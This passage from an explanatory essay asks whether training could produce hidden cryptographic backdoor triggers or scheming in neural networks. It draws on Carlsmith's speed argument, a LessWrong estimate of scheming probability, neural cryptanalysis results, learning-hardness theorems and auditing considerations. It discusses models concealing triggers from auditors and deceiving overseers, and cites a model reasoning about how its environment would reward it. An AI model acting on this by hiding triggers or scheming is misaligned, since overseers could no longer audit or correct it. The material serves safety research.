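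These measurements weaken the speed argument only as far as it rests on recognising the right moment, not on the other computation that scheming would require. The builder of a backdoor does the planning beforehand, and on ordinary inputs the tampered model behaves like the clean one. A schemer would have to derive its good behaviour from a concealed goal. It could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time, but Carlsmith points out that a stored conclusion takes up parameters. Further training might also keep the conclusion and discard the goal behind it.

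Sustaining a second policy also takes work that cipher benchmarks don't measure. Carlsmith's example is Werewolf, a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest. An honest player can just reason about the evidence, while a deceptive one has to work out what an honest player would say while pursuing a different aim.

An unmistakable signal may also come too late. Carlsmith doubts plans that wait for something like the factors of RSA-2048, because by then the model may have contributed a great deal to its overseers' defences. A model that accepted signals that occur more often would have more chances to act, but its scheming would take more computation because it would have to do more checking.

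These disadvantages may not matter much. Carlsmith notes that differences of 0.1 per cent could be outweighed by other influences, such as how much space a model gets for written reasoning or when its developers stop training. He still thinks the speed disadvantage is probably larger than the benefit of a simpler goal, but he finds neither argument strong.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a LessWrong post, goes further for models that write out long chains of reasoning. Its author guesses that the slowdown from scheming doesn't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason this way through reinforcement learning. If such a model started training with a short passage of scheming at the beginning of its reasoning, the author thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that a similar amount of training would leave the passage in place, even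 with a mild penalty on length.

The author nevertheless lowered their estimate that the first systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold will be schemers, from about 25 per cent to about 15. Reinforcement learning adds little information compared with what a model learns from human text, and most of what it adds is skill at the tasks, so the model's written reasoning should stay fairly human. The evidence comes from models from 2025 and earlier, and a commenter disputed part of it, citing an OpenAI model that reasoned at length about how its environment would reward it. The author then restricted the claim to ordinary training environments, without prompts that point towards such behaviour.

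### Attempts to train a network to encrypt

The amount of compute a check needs matters only if training can find the check. Shamir says the usual approach, training a network on pairs of plaintext and encrypted blocks, has failed for AES every time researchers have tried it. A good cipher destroys the simple patterns that training relies on, so the network memorises its examples and can't generalise to new blocks.

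Xiao, Hao and Yao (2019), in *Neural Cryptanalysis*, trained small networks to imitate shortened versions of DES, the 16-round cipher that preceded AES as the American standard. With one round, the best network predicted 99.7 per cent of the output bits. The baseline was 75 per cent, because one round leaves half of the block unscrambled. With two rounds it still beat chance, but with three it stayed at 50 per cent, even after about a million training pairs. Xiao and colleagues could not reproduce earlier papers' claims of success on all 16 rounds.

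Their best network for DES had a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and ran on a laptop, and they suggest that larger networks might get further. *A Machine Learning-Based Framework for Assessing Cryptographic Indistinguishability of Lightweight Block Ciphers* (2024) found a similar pattern for two modern lightweight ciphers, SPECK and SIMON. Its models recognised encrypted messages they had seen in training, but their accuracy fell to about 50 per cent on new ones.

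We would expect failure here if the ciphers are secure, because the networks never received the key, and a network that predicted new blocks reliably would have broken the cipher. A hashed trigger is different because a hash function has no key and its algorithm is public. The security of SHA-256 doesn't imply that a network can't learn to compute it. If training can't find such a circuit, the reason must be something about how training works.

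One suggested obstacle is that training reduces errors in small steps, while a decryption that is almost right looks as random as one that is completely wrong. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) describes the resulting landscape as flat everywhere except at the correct key. The survey also describes AES as beyond what transformers can represent, which is hard to reconcile with the hand-written constructions. *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks* (2026), for instance, maps three families of hash functions onto transformers and checks the predicted sizes against compiled circuits. It leaves open whether gradient descent could learn them.

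Ordinary language-model training would give even less guidance than these experiments. Xiao and colleagues gave their networks the correct output for every example, whereas a trigger check that never passes on the training text does not lower the training loss.

### What the theorems cover

Several theorems on the difficulty of learning rest on the same kind of assumption as cryptography. A *halfspace* is the set of inputs for which a weighted sum exceeds some threshold, and an intersection of halfspaces contains only the inputs that pass every such test. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, intersections of n^ε halfspaces are hard to learn for any constant ε > 0, if certain lattice problems are hard. Here n is the number of input variables, so with 10,000 variables and ε = ½ the intersection has 100 halfspaces. The theorem holds even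 if the learner may return any program, not only a network.

*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) gives a second result, about neurons whose response repeats like a wave. Earlier proofs had shown that gradient-based methods struggle to learn such functions. The paper shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, every polynomial-time method struggles too. Both theorems show that small networks can compute functions that nobody can efficiently learn from examples. They don't show that practical networks are unlearnable, because real data may be much more helpful than the data in the proof. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes this point about the first theorem.

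Neither theorem settles the case of one fixed, public function such as SHA-256. An algorithm can "learn" a fixed function just by returning it, so a proof that the function is hard to learn has to specify the learning method. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove such a result for parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even, in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. (This is Ohad Shamir, not the Adi Shamir of the AES network.) A layer of k + 1 ReLU neurons can compute the parity of k bits exactly, and linear algebra can identify which bits matter from a modest number of examples. But gradient descent with ordinary random starting weights and random perturbations fails on every sufficiently long parity.

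This happens because the training examples' pushes on a neuron's weights nearly cancel. A neuron with random weights is active on roughly half of all inputs, and that half contains almost equal numbers of odd and even strings. Shoshani and Shamir prove that the average squared imbalance is less than 6e^(−k/4), which is about 10⁻²¹ for 200 bits. The perturbations then dominate, and the weights change at random.

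The theorem's constants are large. For a parity of 3,000 bits, a network just wide enough to compute it, and perturbations of unit variance, the theorem guarantees that training fails for runs of up to about 28 billion steps. For 128 bits it guarantees nothing, although in practice gradient methods already fail on moderately long parities. The result also depends on the starting weights. Contrived architectures and starting weights can make a network carry out the linear algebra itself, and *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) suggests that carefully chosen starting weights would be enough, even if they contained no information about the parity.

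Transformers can learn some hidden arithmetic through training. A linear congruential generator produces each number by multiplying the previous one by a constant, adding another constant and keeping the remainder after division by a modulus m. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), transformers learned to predict such sequences for moduli up to 2³². Permuted congruential generators also scramble the result, though not to a cryptographic standard. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers could predict these too, but that the number of earlier outputs they needed for 90 per cent accuracy grew as √m. If that trend held, a modulus of 2¹²⁸ would require on the order of 2⁶⁴ outputs, far more than a model could read.

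Networks have also learned to hide information when the training objective rewarded it. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (2016), networks exchanged messages that an opposing network could not read. In one successful run, the scrambling depended on the key, and changing a single bit affected several parts of the output. Training often failed, with a success rate of one third in one configuration. The learned scheme only had to defeat the opponent it trained against, a much weaker requirement than resisting cryptanalysts.

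### Triggers that need no cipher

ARC considers it "rather unlikely" that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the obfuscated pseudorandom function in its impossibility proof. The experiments and theorems support that view for exact cryptographic circuits in general but don't prove it. ARC doesn't find this very reassuring, though, because a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Most trained networks are still largely unreadable to researchers, so hidden behaviour could escape an auditor without any cryptography.

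A learned trigger only has to be hard for the auditor to produce during testing, not infeasible for everyone to find. The future situations that Hubinger discusses in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* are an example. Recognising such a situation is ordinary pattern recognition, which models learn well in training.

A learned trigger gives the defender an advantage that a hash check doesn't, because a good imitation of the situation it responds to might partly set it off. The theorems about signatures don't protect this kind of trigger, and it would stay secret only until auditors got good at imitating the situation or at reading the network.

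A model that writes out its reasoning or runs programs could test a digest with ordinary software, so it would not need gradient descent to build a hash function into its weights. The test would then appear in the model's written steps or in the record of the programs it ran, where a monitor could look for it.

### A cipher supplied to the model

Weng, Weng and Li (2026), in *A Built-in Crypto Expert for Artificial Intelligence*, describe a case that is partly learned and partly hand-written. To protect users' data, they have a language model encrypt sensitive tokens itself. They use a mixture-of-experts model, in which a learned router sends each token to some of several specialised subnetworks, and make one of those subnetworks a cipher.

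Real AES works only on bits, so training can't pass gradients through it. Weng and colleagues built a smooth stand-in from special neurons that imitate its operations. It matches AES on zeros and ones but also responds to small changes, so the rest of the model can learn from its output. During training the model learned which tokens to send to the stand-in, and afterwards Weng and colleagues replaced it with a real AES implementation. They report that the design needs fewer neurons and less time than the earlier ReLU version and doesn't hurt the model's performance on its tasks. These claims come from a first-version preprint, and other groups have yet to check them.

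To develop a trigger circuit through training alone, a model would have to learn both a cipher and when to use it. In the experiment, the model learned when to use a cipher that people had supplied. This required judging which tokens are sensitive, the kind of approximate classification that networks usually learn well. On the present evidence, an auditor who found an exact AES or SHA-256 circuit in a model's weights would have good reason to suspect that a person had put it there.
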